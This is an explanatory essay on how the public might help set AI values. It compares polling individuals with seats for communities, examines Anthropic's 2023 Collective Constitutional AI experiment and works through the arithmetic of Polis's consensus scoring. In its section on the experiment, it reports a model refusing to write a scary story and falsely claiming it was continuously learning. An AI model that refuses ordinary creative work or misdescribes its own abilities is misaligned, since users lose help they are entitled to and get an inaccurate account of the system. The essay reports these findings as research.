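# Polling Individuals or Representing Groups When the Public Helps Set AI Values

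## What is the difference between polling individuals and representing groups?

AI norm-setting means deciding the written principles or training signals that shape how an AI system behaves. The companies that build the systems do most of this themselves, but since about 2023 some of them, and some governments, have asked outsiders to help in two ways. One is to collect the views of many separate people and add them up, as the company Anthropic did in Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment in which members of the American public voted on rules for a chatbot. The other is to give a group, such as a religious minority or an Indigenous nation, a representative in the process.

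The practical reason to ask outsiders is that a developer writes the principles it trains a model on, and millions of people who had no say live with the result. Those principles affect which medical questions the model answers, which jokes it declines to tell and how it describes a religion. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asked who has the right to make such decisions in a world of competing values, and how to prevent some people from simply imposing their views on others. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) separates this from the question of whether a model does what its makers intended. Even if a model met its objectives perfectly, the people living with it could still ask what right the company had to set them.

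An AI constitution is a written set of principles that a developer uses in training to shape a model's behaviour. (OpenAI calls its equivalent the Model Spec.) *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes the original method in two stages. The model first learns from answers revised to fit passages of the constitution, and is then rewarded in further training for answers that fit. Anthropic now uses its constitution at several points in training its model, Claude. Claude writes conversations in which the principles matter, produces answers that follow them and ranks possible answers, and later versions of Claude can train on all of that material. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, but concedes that Claude does not always live up to it. One sentence in it about sacred texts could therefore affect the answers Claude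 gives everyone who asks it about religion.

In preference training, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to build a scoring model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then adjusts the chatbot until high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes these steps as one part of a longer training process today. The choices convey people's values to the chatbot without anyone having to write them down. According to an early OpenAI paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the values in its case were those of the labelers OpenAI had hired and of its researchers, who wrote the labelers' instructions and answered their questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

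Neither technique determines whose values are used. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that either experts or the affected public could write a constitution or provide preference data. At present, the developers' own staff have the largest role. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company may propose a change, a broad set of internal stakeholders approves the final text, and public feedback is one input among several. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts, and *Claude's Constitution* credits contributors "at Anthropic and beyond".

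### Twenty thousand speakers and a chatbot

Suppose a country of 10 million people contains a community of 20,000 with its own language. "Community" here means a group whose members share an identity, a practice or a history before any consultation begins. Collectors printed some of this community's sacred stories a century ago, so a chatbot used across the country can retell them. By custom, only certain elders tell some of the stories, and only in winter. The developer needs a rule for whether the chatbot should retell the stories in full to anyone who asks, give a short summary, or send the user to the community.

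The community is invented, but people do ask chatbots such questions. Engelmann and Susser (2026) begin *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* with a user who asks a chatbot to explain the ritual practices of a religious holiday in another country. They observe that any reply is a value-laden picture of a group.

The developer might commission a poll of 1,000 people, a realistic size given that OpenAI has run pilot studies in which around 1,000 individuals reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The community makes up 0.2 per cent of the country, so a representative sample of 1,000 contains two of its members on average. If the sampling is random, roughly one sample in seven contains no speaker of the language, and only about one in twenty contains five or more.

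Suppose that 80 per cent of the rest of the country would let the chatbot retell the stories in full, and that 90 per cent of the community would not. National support would then be 79.86 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if the community had agreed with everybody else. That difference is far smaller than the sampling error of a poll this size, which is around 2.5 points either way, so nobody could tell from the headline figure whether the community objected. The poll would still measure national opinion as intended, and it would count each speaker exactly as much as any other citizen. *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes the general risk: a system can reflect the values of a majority while it imposes serious burdens on a minority. In this case, most of the majority are mildly curious about the stories, while the 20,000 speakers would bear the burden of a wrong answer.

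When pollsters have too little data on a group, the standard remedy is to interview more of its members and weight their answers down. The developer could interview 200 extra speakers of the language and still count the community as 0.2 per cent of the total. It would then know fairly well what speakers think and could publish their answers separately, while the national total would stay the same, give or take sampling error. Pollsters can therefore hear much more from a group without giving it more weight in the result.

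Or the developer could set up a panel of twelve to write its rules on religion and culture, and reserve one seat for the community. (A seat is a place in a decision-making or advisory body that only the named group may fill.) The developer would then hear from one person instead of the poll's two, but she could discuss the stories throughout the meetings and raise things that no one thought to put in a questionnaire. She might explain that the printed versions run two stories together, or that the winter rule covers only some of the stories and the community would be content with a summary that names its cultural centre. She could also object to the question itself. If the panel votes, she has one vote in twelve, which is about forty times the community's share of the population, but she can still lose eleven to one.

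A single representative can also hide disagreement within the group. Some of the 20,000 may want every story online because their grandchildren live abroad and would not otherwise learn them. Interviews with 200 speakers would probably have revealed this, but the woman in the seat might not mention it. Engelmann and Susser note that members of a group can disagree about whether a portrayal is accurate, and that the group's boundaries are often disputed too, which leaves it unclear who has the authority to decide.

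### Four tests for any process

Real consultations mix features of the poll and the panel, and readers can learn little about the mixture from names like "public input" or "community engagement". They can learn more by asking who can take part, what unit the process counts, who can block a result, and who authorises the speaker.

A random poll selects people by chance, so anyone in the country might be called and nobody can insist on being called. Reserved seats go to members of particular groups, so somebody has to decide who is a member. Many consultations instead publish an open call, and the participants are those who heard about it and had time to take part.

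A simple poll counts each person, while the panel counts each seat, however many people it represents. Some consultation software instead sorts participants into opinion groups, clusters of people who happened to vote alike, and measures agreement cluster by cluster. An opinion group need not be a community, since the two speakers in the sample might land in different clusters, each among strangers. Beltoft and colleagues propose a constitution that would print a minority wording beside the main one, with the same standing, where informed deliberation has failed to end a disagreement about values. The disagreement must also be held by a constituency rather than by individuals. Two dissenting answers in a sample of 1,000 would hardly meet that requirement, but a sustained objection from the community might.

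In the versions described so far, neither the respondents nor the woman on the panel can block a rule, and the developer can ignore both. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein arranged forms of citizen participation on a ladder by how much of this kind of power they give citizens. Exercises staged to make a decision look participatory are at the bottom, consultation with no duty to act on it is in the middle, and partnership and citizen control are at the top. Beltoft and colleagues borrow the ladder and ask designers to state which rung a process occupies. A veto over rules about the stories would move the community up several rungs, but only on that subject. A community with its own model would not need a veto. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes this for video game characters. Each community would own and align the model that portrays it, without anyone else's agreement, and a faction that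 disliked the portrayal could form a subgroup and make another model.

A group authorises someone when it gives them the power to speak for it, which it can also take back. A poll respondent does not need authorisation because she speaks only for herself. The woman on the panel does need it, and being a member of the community is not enough. If the developer found her through a university contact, the panel has a speaker of the language but no representative of the community. She would be a representative if the community's council had elected her and could recall her, even if she said the same things.

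Applied to variants of the example, the tests come out as follows.

| Design | Who gets in | Unit | Who can block a rule | Who authorises the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National sample of 1,000 | Anyone, by chance | One person | The developer | No one; each speaks for herself |
| The same poll with 200 extra speakers | Anyone, by chance, with better odds for speakers | One person, weighted | The developer | No one; each speaks for herself |
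| Seat that the developer fills | A member whom the developer picks | One seat in twelve | The developer | No one in the community |
| Seat that the council fills | The council's delegate | One seat in twelve | The developer | The council |
| The council's seat plus a veto on the stories | The council's delegate | One seat in twelve | The developer; on the stories, also the community | The council |
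| A model that the community owns | Whomever the community chooses | Whatever the community chooses | The community | The community, by its own rules |

### Whose interest, whose claim, and who acts on it

In AI norm-setting, a claim is a justified demand to have a say over AI values, which others have a duty to respect. On the individualist theory, only individual people hold such claims. A developer may still reserve seats for groups or consult councils, but only as a way of serving individuals. On the collective theory, some claims belong to a group. The members may hold a claim jointly, so that it is "their" claim and none of them holds it alone. Or the group may hold it as a body, so that it is "its" claim and outlasts changes of membership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* uses the same two pronouns to mark this distinction.

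A claim can be limited to members of a group and still belong to each of them individually. In the encyclopedia's example, the law may reserve certain waters for an Indigenous minority but give the fishing right to each member, who can choose whether to use it. The philosopher Will Kymlicka calls rights restricted in this way "group-differentiated", and they may be individual rights or group rights. The chatbot's developer could promise every speaker of the language that she may challenge a translation and receive a reasoned answer. Only speakers would have that claim, and each would have it separately. A promise that the community will decide whether the chatbot tells the winter stories would create a group claim, because no single speaker could use it or waive it.

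People debating this subject often fail to distinguish whose interest is at stake, who holds the claim, and who exercises it. Interests are the easiest of the three to identify. An elder has an interest in the winter rule, a teenager in learning the stories correctly, and a user in the capital in getting an answer. The community may also have an interest in its tradition's survival that is more than the sum of its members' interests, though philosophers disagree about that.

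Establishing that a community has an interest does not settle whether the community or its members hold the claims based on it. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) credits communities with a legitimate interest in deciding how AI systems represent their traditions. An individualist could agree that this interest is important but hold that any resulting claims belong to 20,000 individual people. *Group rights and shared interests* takes roughly this view, arguing that where shared interests ground rights at all, it is more plausible that the members hold those rights individually. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, instead assign a "Right to AI" to every individual and community that AI systems affect. A speaker who wants the stories online and her council could each invoke that right against the other.

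A person can exercise a claim without holding it, as a lawyer does for a client. The woman on the panel might be acting for 20,000 individuals or for a single client, the community. If the community decided what she should say by a referendum with one vote for each adult speaker, the referendum would count individuals, but the claim they were exercising might still belong to the community.

How far the holder of a right can differ from whoever exercises it depends on what a right is. On the interest theory, a being holds a right when its interest is weighty enough to put others under a duty, and someone else may exercise the right, as a guardian does for an infant. On the choice theory, a right-holder must be able to control the other party's duty, by insisting on it or waiving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Adina Preda, a defender of the choice theory, for the conclusion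 that groups can hold rights only if they are organised and have collective decision procedures. Ethnic and linguistic groups without such procedures would hold no rights as groups, though their members might hold individual rights connected with their language. On this view, whether the 20,000 speakers could hold rights as a group would depend largely on whether they have a council or some other settled way of making decisions together.

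## How did Anthropic's 2023 experiment turn individual votes into rules for a model?

In 2023 Claude followed a constitution that Anthropic's employees had put together, drawing partly on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic wanted to know what would change if people outside the company wrote one instead. With the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that runs public consultations on AI, it asked about a thousand Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" and trained a model on the rules the participants picked. Anthropic first described the experiment in a blog post, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) gave a fuller account in a paper also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*. They believe theirs was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public.

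### Who counted as the public

Anthropic considered recruiting participants by advertising on social media, asking its staff's contacts, or starting from associations such as Black in AI, LatinX in AI and Women in Machine Learning and letting members refer other people. Starting from associations would have recruited people through groups they already belonged to, although associations of people who work in AI are a limited way to reach Black or Latino Americans in general. Anthropic chose a representative national sample as a reasonable and manageable first step.

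The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. Huang and colleagues relied on the company's categories, which did not include race, so they could not check whether Black or Native Americans took part in proportion to their share of the population.

Recruits also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The researchers added this screening test because pilot participants had submitted confused and off-topic text. They assumed it would not bias the sample much, since a March 2023 survey had found that 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But many people who had heard of ChatGPT might not have recently both talked and read about generative AI, so the test may have excluded far more than the remaining 42 per cent. Someone who had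 never used a chatbot, but belonged to a community that chatbots describe, would probably have failed it.

### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The researchers added 21 seed statements as examples of usable rules. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense entries.

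Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 survived moderation. CIP moderated them alone, using criteria it had set with Anthropic in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse, and anything that a change to the constitution could not make the model do. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity" for that last reason, because the chatbot had no way to report anything. The same criterion would probably have excluded demands about who decides. A speaker of the minority language in the earlier example might have written that the chatbot must ask her council before it tells a winter story, but no chatbot could do that by choosing its words differently.

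Participants cast 38,252 votes. The paper gives an average of 34 per person, though dividing the total by 1,002 people gives 38. Either way, most participants saw only a fraction of the statements. Even if every vote had gone to one of the 275 statements that were kept, each would have received about 139 votes, from roughly one participant in seven. If Polis had shown statements at random, there would have been about a three in four chance that neither of the two minority-language speakers expected in such a sample saw a given statement.

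The researchers chose statements by ranking them on group-aware consensus, a Polis score that multiplies together the rates of agreement in each opinion group. Polis found two groups, which Huang and colleagues show had 708 and 386 people in the raw data, before the team removed invalid participants. The lowest score that got a statement in was 0.723, so a statement that 85 per cent of each group agreed with would have fallen just short, at 0.7225. A "pass" also lowered a statement's score, because the score counts only the people who agree.

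The researchers set the cut-off by counting the distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, which came to 95, and accepting the highest-ranked public statements until those also contained 95 ideas. They had not changed the training method and thought it more likely to work on a text of similar length and density. They acknowledge that there was no single correct threshold. Since the median statement scored 0.70, many statements fell just below the cut-off, and the researchers would have accepted more of the public's ideas if Anthropic's constitution had contained more.

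Three people then merged overlapping statements and reworded the results as instructions for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", and three statements about people with disabilities became one principle. Anthropic was unsure about merging statements. Keeping the duplicates would in some ways have preserved majority opinion better, but removing them avoided giving an idea extra weight just because several people had submitted it. The public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's.

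None of these steps recorded how much a rule mattered to the people voting on it. Huang and colleagues gave all the chosen principles equal weight, which they list as a limitation because some principles were probably more important to participants than others.

### Two models with different constitutions

The researchers estimated that the two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public constitution emphasises objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and more often describes behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Some of its principles are uncontroversial but hard to apply, such as choosing the response that is "most worthwhile" or has "the most good qualities".

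Anthropic then trained two small models, the Public model using the public constitution and the Standard model using Anthropic's. For each prompt in a large collection, a grader model compared two possible responses and picked the one that better fitted a principle. Everything except the constitution was the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seed, so any difference between the models had to come from the constitutions. Anthropic later thought using the same prompts for both models was probably a mistake, because some of the public principles might have had little to do with those prompts.

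Staff also had to make choices that no participant voted on. Early versions of the models apologised for their previous harmful responses when a user typed "hey". The training data had put so much weight on harmlessness that the models had become tiresome, and the team reduced that weight after people tried them. Anthropic doubted that the team could have trained the models without close help from the original developers of the technique. A community that wanted to repeat the exercise by itself in 2023 would have needed technical expertise as well as a list of agreed principles.

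On general ability the two models were nearly equal.

| Measure | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a test of knowledge and language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K, a test of school mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The two ratings come from people who chatted with a pair of models at once and chose the better reply. They use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 22-point lead means winning about 53 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues call that lead only just statistically significant, whereas the 2023 blog post reported no significant difference.

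The public constitution did best on bias. The researchers used BBQ, a test that asks a model questions about people without giving it enough information to answer, and checks whether it falls back on a stereotype. The Public model had lower bias scores than the Standard model on all nine dimensions, which include age, nationality, race, religion and disability. The drop was especially large for disability and physical appearance. The researchers suggest that the principle on accessibility may explain the drop for disability. Another possible cause is that the Public model was generally more reluctant to commit to an answer, which would lower its bias scores because the right response to these questions is that there isn't enough information. It did decline to answer more often on another test. The researchers did not separate the two explanations.

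This result is encouraging for someone who thinks only individuals hold claims over AI values. The vote did not represent any religious or ethnic group as a group, yet the resulting model stereotyped members of such groups less. But BBQ measures one kind of harm, which outsiders can define and score without asking anyone in the group. It would not detect a chatbot that described a religion without stereotypes but retold a story that its elders tell only in winter.

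The political test, OpinionQA, compares a model's answers to American opinion survey questions with those of different political groups. Both models resembled liberals more than conservatives. Though the Public model was trained on rules that Americans had voted for, it scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the Standard model on similarity to every group, from very conservative to very liberal.

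Huang and colleagues attribute this to refusals. The public principles call for impartiality, so the Public model more often declined to give an opinion, which made it less like people who answer. If they are right, the result reflects the difference between sharing the public's opinions and behaving as the public wants a chatbot to behave, either of which can be called "representing the public." Participants were choosing the behavior, and a conservative and a liberal can both want a chatbot that stays out of politics.

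Anthropic has since tried to make Claude politically neutral. According to Fortune (2025), the company rewrote Claude's standing instructions to discourage unsolicited political opinions, and scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94 per cent for even-handedness in its own evaluation. The 2023 participants asked for something similar, but this does not show that their votes prompted Anthropic's efforts.

When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why it was not, while the Standard model declined to take a view. The Public model also refused to write a very scary story. The paper links this refusal to the principle "Choose the response that is least scary", though the same constitution also includes principles favoring the most creative response and the most helpful one. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model said it was continuously learning and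 improving. That answer fits a principle about learning from mistakes, but the model was not learning from its conversations, and other principles call for accuracy.

Participants voted on each of these principles separately, and nobody asked them which should take priority when two conflicted. Huang and colleagues say they left such trade-offs to the model. They also regret that participants saw no examples of model behaviour while voting. People who approved of an AI that is not scary may have been thinking of threats to the user, and might have voted differently if they had seen a model refuse to tell a ghost story.

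### The disagreements that dropped out

Two of the 21 seed statements were direct opposites. Under one, the AI would put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and under the other, it would put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither got enough agreement across the two opinion groups, so the researchers left both out.

Neither statement proposed giving communities a say over AI, so the split does not show whether Americans think groups have such a claim. It does show how the method handles a conflict of values. The public constitution still calls for responses that encourage the common good and help communities flourish together, and elsewhere for responses that respect human autonomy, but it does not rank these aims. If a user's request set the two against each other, the answer would depend on how training had happened to balance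 the principles, and no one could learn that balance from the published text.

The same pattern appears in the other seed statements. Before the vote, the researchers marked eight of the 21 as potentially controversial. Besides the opposed pair, these concerned conspiracy theories, non-Western perspectives, marginalised communities, historical injustices, free speech and support for democracy. The final constitution contains a principle against expanding on conspiracy theories, but nothing that closely matches any of the other seven. Nine of the thirteen uncontroversial seeds, on matters such as helpfulness, racism, torture and threats to humanity, reappear almost unchanged or as part of a merged principle.

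Huang and colleagues present the low level of division as a good sign. On their polarisation index, a statement scores 1 when agreement and disagreement are equal and 0 when everyone who votes is on one side, and the median was 0.25. That score reflects the statements people wrote as much as the people themselves. A thousand Americans who agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind may still disagree about what it should tell a teenager about abortion, and Huang and colleagues warn that people can accept a principle but differ over how to apply it.

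*Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) questions the assumption that such consultations must end in agreed principles. It cites vTaiwan, a Taiwanese consultation process that has used Polis. vTaiwan's representatives said they used statements only to start in-person negotiations. Under that approach, the two opposed statements would have been the most useful product of the vote, because they gave the two sides something to discuss. Anthropic's training method needed a list of instructions, so a statement that half the participants might reject was of no use.

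### Respect for people outside the electorate

Anthropic's own constitution had four principles about people whom American developers might overlook. Under these principles, the model should choose the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive to a non-Western audience, a non-Western cultural tradition, people with a non-Western education or background, and people from a less industrialised, less rich or less capitalistic nation or culture. The researchers gave participants a version of these principles as a seed statement: "The AI should be respectful of non-Western perspectives."

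No such principle appears among the 75 in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*. The researchers based seven seed statements on Anthropic's text, and the other six all have recognisable counterparts in the public constitution. The paper does not explain why this one is absent or give its votes, so readers cannot tell from it whether participants disagreed with the statement or mostly passed. The anonymised votes, which the team released separately, would show which happened.

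The public text does mention groups. One principle asks for understanding of people with disabilities, and another for acceptance of people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds. Readers cannot trace the second to the participants' words, because the paper's table of merged statements repeats the entries for a different principle in that row. Both principles concern how a chatbot should treat a person with a certain characteristic. They would help a member of a minority who wanted courteous and accurate answers, but they give her community no say in what those answers contain.

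Most of the people the non-Western statement concerns live outside the United States and could not vote on it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the constitution is unlikely to reflect the values of other publics. When staff write the document, they can include a rule for people who are absent if one of them thinks to do so, whereas a national vote includes such a rule only if enough voters agree.

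The staff's good intentions also have limits. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared a Claude Sonnet model's answers to 55 World Values Survey questions with data from 90 countries. The model's values were closest to those of Northern European and English-speaking countries.

### Votes without demographics

The team had some demographic information about the participants but decided not to use it to analyse the votes. Huang and colleagues cite privacy, and say they did not want to claim that the participants' input "spoke for" any demographic group or to draw attention to differences of opinion between groups.

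The second reason has some force. Suppose that 150 of the participants were over 65. A headline about what older Americans want from AI would have made them look like delegates, though no association of older Americans had authorised them. But pollsters routinely report how older people voted without implying that respondents speak for anyone but themselves. The researchers could have published the same kind of breakdown with a warning that the participants were not delegates.

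The paper does not report how demographic subgroups voted, so it cannot show whether a principle that was popular overall was unpopular among, say, the poorest participants. The two opinion groups don't fill this gap, because the paper does not describe who was in them. This weakens two of its more hopeful suggestions. The paper suggests that public participation could "potentially transcend partisan divides", but reports no votes by party. It also argues that low polarisation makes subgroups less likely to feel poorly represented and reject the principles, which is hard to judge without subgroup results.

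Privacy is a better reason for withholding figures on small groups than on large ones, because two respondents from a tiny community might be easy to identify, while several hundred women or men would not be. The team could have published results for the large categories and withheld the rest. It seems to have recognised the case for this, since it recommends such analysis to future researchers to ensure that marginalised people are adequately represented. The analysis would have made little difference for the smallest communities, because two people are too few to analyse and the survey company had no data on race.

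### What Anthropic did with the method afterwards

CIP wanted communities around the world to use the method to train models specific to their own cultures, and Anthropic wrote in a December 2023 policy memo that the process could serve specific communities as well as broader publics. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) goes further, arguing that an AI constitution should come from a particular political community and express its commitments, whereas private companies tend to build for a global market. The 2023 experiment fell well short of this. Its participants were a sample of a political community, but no public body had asked them to write anything, and its organisers avoid claiming that the result represents the will of the American public.

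One principle from this research reached a commercial product. According to the Claude 3 model card, the technical description Anthropic published with those models in March 2024, the company added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution. The addition fits the experiment's results, since accessibility was one of the clearest differences between the two texts and bias fell most sharply in a few categories that included disability. However, Anthropic chose which of the public's ideas to adopt, and participants could not require it to adopt the others.

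The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 has different origins. It is a long prose document that explains its reasoning, whereas the 2023 text was a list of short comparisons. Its acknowledgements name Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, as the primary author, and credit Joe Carlsmith and Chris Olah, also of Anthropic, with significant parts. Several Claude models and people outside the company commented on it, and Anthropic has also held talks with religious thinkers. The acknowledgements do not mention the 2023 vote. Some of the public's ideas may have survived from the earlier list, but the document does not attribute any of its contents to them.

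In a 2026 survey of Americans' attitudes to AI, Anthropic found that 64 per cent were worried about AI displacing jobs. Answers like these show what people fear, but Anthropic's staff must then decide what, if anything, Claude should do about it. The 2023 participants influenced the model more directly, because the researchers turned their statements into training instructions with as few changes of wording as they could.

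Even a constitution written entirely by the public would leave some important decisions with the company. Huang and colleagues note that their method does not extend to an AI developer's organisation or governance. In February 2026, for example, the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. As *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out, the constitution played no role in the dispute because it does not govern military deployments. Anthropic had set those limits in its contracts, which the public had not voted on.

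## Can a voting rule protect a community, or does it need seats?

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026), who researches law and AI at Oxford, objects that the constitution Americans wrote for Anthropic's 2023 experiment came from majority rule. By Caputo's account, the majority view of each statement decided whether it was included, and the process left minority views aside. Caputo considers this a serious fault because one of the main purposes of constitutional law is to give minorities some protections that a majority cannot vote away.

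In the experiment, Huang and colleagues ranked statements by group-aware consensus rather than majority rule. They multiplied the opinion groups' rates of agreement together to help guard against the "tyranny of the majority". Suppose that 90 per cent of the larger group (708 people) had agreed with a statement, but only 40 per cent of the smaller group (386 people). About 72 per cent of all participants would have supported the statement, but its score would have been 0.36, half of what it needed.

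Caputo's criticism of what the constitution left out is stronger. The score lets one group's dislike exclude a statement, but a statement can't get in just because one group cares about it. Huang and colleagues published the statements that most clearly distinguished each opinion group, and such statements had little chance of becoming principles, whichever group they came from. The score also protects a minority only if the software has identified it as a group.

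### How Polis finds its groups

Polis starts from a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records "agree" as 1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0 (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). Most cells are empty because hardly anybody votes on every statement, so Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements. Participants in the 2023 experiment cast about 14 per cent of the votes they could have cast, so roughly six cells in seven would have held an average instead of somebody's opinion.

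Each participant is now a list of 275 numbers, which Polis reduces to two by principal components analysis. This technique finds the combination of statements on which participants differ most and scores everyone on it, then does the same with the differences that remain. The two scores are each participant's coordinates on a flat map, where people who voted alike are usually close together. The averages in the empty cells pull people who voted little closer to the centre, so Polis moves them back out. Someone who voted on 38 of the 275 statements would end up about 2.7 times as far from the centre as the raw calculation put her.

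Polis then divides the map into clusters using k-means, which places a few centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its participants, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Polis tries two, three, four and five clusters and keeps the number that separates people best, so it never finds more than five groups, even in a country with more than five peoples.

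A two-dimensional map also omits much of the variation in how people vote. In a Taiwanese consultation about Uber, with 1,238 participants and 98 statements after data cleaning, the main axis captured 22 per cent of the variation and the second axis 6.2 per cent, so more than 70 per cent did not appear on the map. The main axis separated Uber's supporters from its opponents, which was what the organisers most needed to know. But it would have been hard to find a community on the map that agreed with its neighbours about nearly everything and objected strongly to one proposal.

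### Twenty voters in a cluster of four hundred

For a statement s, the score is

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

where each factor is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees with the statement.

Suppose 1,000 people vote on whether a chatbot should retell any traditional story in full to a user who asks. Twenty of them belong to one people, meaning a community that claims a right to govern itself, and all twenty vote no. Of the other 980, 90 per cent vote yes. Polis sorts the voters into clusters of 600 and 400, and places the twenty in the smaller one because they vote like its other members on most subjects. The yes vote is 90 per cent in the larger cluster and 85.5 per cent (342 people) in the smaller. The statement's score is the product of the two, 0.90 × 0.855 = 0.77. The unanimous objection of the people whose stories these are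 has lowered it by 0.04, from 0.81, and it is still above the 0.723 that a statement needed in 2023.

If Polis had treated the twenty as a group of their own, their factor, and therefore the score, would have been zero. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, writes in *Group Informed Consensus* that even one small group united in opposition can keep a statement from scoring highly. This applies only to groups the software has identified. It also warns on the same page that scores can vary significantly with how the software draws the groups.

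Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a similar problem for models that try to match a population's opinions. If 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of an equally large group prefer a certain answer, a model that swapped the two figures would match the overall average exactly but be wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Looking at smaller groups would help, but Wu and Bodhwani point out that smaller groups bring more sampling error.

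Polis adjusts for small samples by adding one to the number of agreements and two to the number of votes, so a group with no votes on a statement counts as evenly split. If all twenty people in a group vote no, the group's factor is 1/22 instead of zero, and the score is about 0.04.

The adjustment gives odd results when few people vote. If the twenty voted as sparsely as the 2023 participants did, only about three would vote on each statement. If all three agreed, their factor would be 4/5. A statement with 90 per cent support in both large clusters would then score 0.65 and miss the 2023 cut-off, although none of the twenty had opposed it. If one of the three disagreed, the factor would drop to 3/5, and that one vote would cut the score by a quarter.

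Every additional group also lowers the scores of popular statements, because each new factor is less than one.

| Opinion groups | Score when 90% of every group agrees | Agreement needed in every group to reach 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.810 | 85.0% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 89.8% |
| 4 | 0.656 | 92.2% |
| 5 | 0.590 | 93.7% |

Huang and colleagues needed a set number of ideas, so they would probably have accepted lower scores if Polis had found five groups. If an organiser instead fixes the cut-off score in advance, recognising one more community makes every rule harder to pass, including the rules that community wants.

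Remesh, a commercial platform, avoids this drawback. Its organisers typically name the groups beforehand, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding exercise, and a statement's score is the lowest approval rate in any group, according to *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026). If 90 per cent of every group agrees, the score is 0.90 whether there are two groups or twenty. The choice of formula seems to matter little when there are only two groups. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that the lowest rate and the product track each other closely in Polis data with two main groups. The twenty voters would gain much more from having their own group than from a different formula.

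Blair and colleagues doubt that any single set of clusters deserves so much influence. They tested Polis's method on approval votes collected during the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, which covered every voter's opinion of every candidate. Even with no votes missing, the method ranked François Bayrou, a centrist whom 47 per cent of the 2007 voters approved of, eleventh out of twelve. When they hid some of the votes and compared the new rankings with the originals, Polis's ranking became noticeably worse once more than half the votes were missing. When they hid votes in the pattern that Polis's own system for choosing statements would produce, the ranking tended to run opposite to the original at low rates of voting.

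The median Polis dataset in the collection they used contains 15.5 per cent of the possible votes, close to the 14 per cent in Anthropic's experiment. But 15 per cent of a ballot with twelve candidates is about two votes per person, whereas the 2023 participants averaged 38, which gave the software much more data on each person. The French results are a good reason to re-analyse the 2023 votes with other clusters, which the published data would allow, but they do not show that the 2023 clusters were wrong.

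As an alternative, Blair and colleagues use each statement to split the voters into those who approve of it and those who do not. They measure how well the statement under test does on both sides of each split, then average the results over all the splits. In their tests, this method was far steadier when votes were missing, but it would do very little for the twenty. Suppose that they alone approved of one of 275 statements, "Ask our council first". That split would reveal their objection to the retelling of stories, but because it is only one of 275, it would lower the average by less than 0.004.

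### Swapping ballots

A voting rule satisfies anonymity if the result stays the same when voters swap ballots. Blair and colleagues associate this condition with "one person, one vote" and treat it as one of the mildest requirements in voting theory.

Clusters built from votes satisfy anonymity. If one of the twenty swapped completed ballots with someone in the cluster of 600, the two would trade places on the map and every score would stay the same. (In practice, the order of voting can make a small difference because Polis updates its clusters as votes arrive.) Scoring a named group separately can violate anonymity. Suppose the organisers hold a list of the twenty, and someone on it swaps ballots with an outsider who said yes to the retelling of stories. The listed group's rate of agreement rises from zero to one in twenty, although the pile of ballots has not changed.

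Anonymous ballots can still have unequal effects. In 2023, one more agreement raised the agreement rate more in the group of 386 than in the group of 708, so where the two groups agreed at similar rates, a vote in the smaller group moved the score about 1.8 times as far. But voters got this advantage by voting like the smaller group, whatever community they belonged to, and would have lost it by voting differently.

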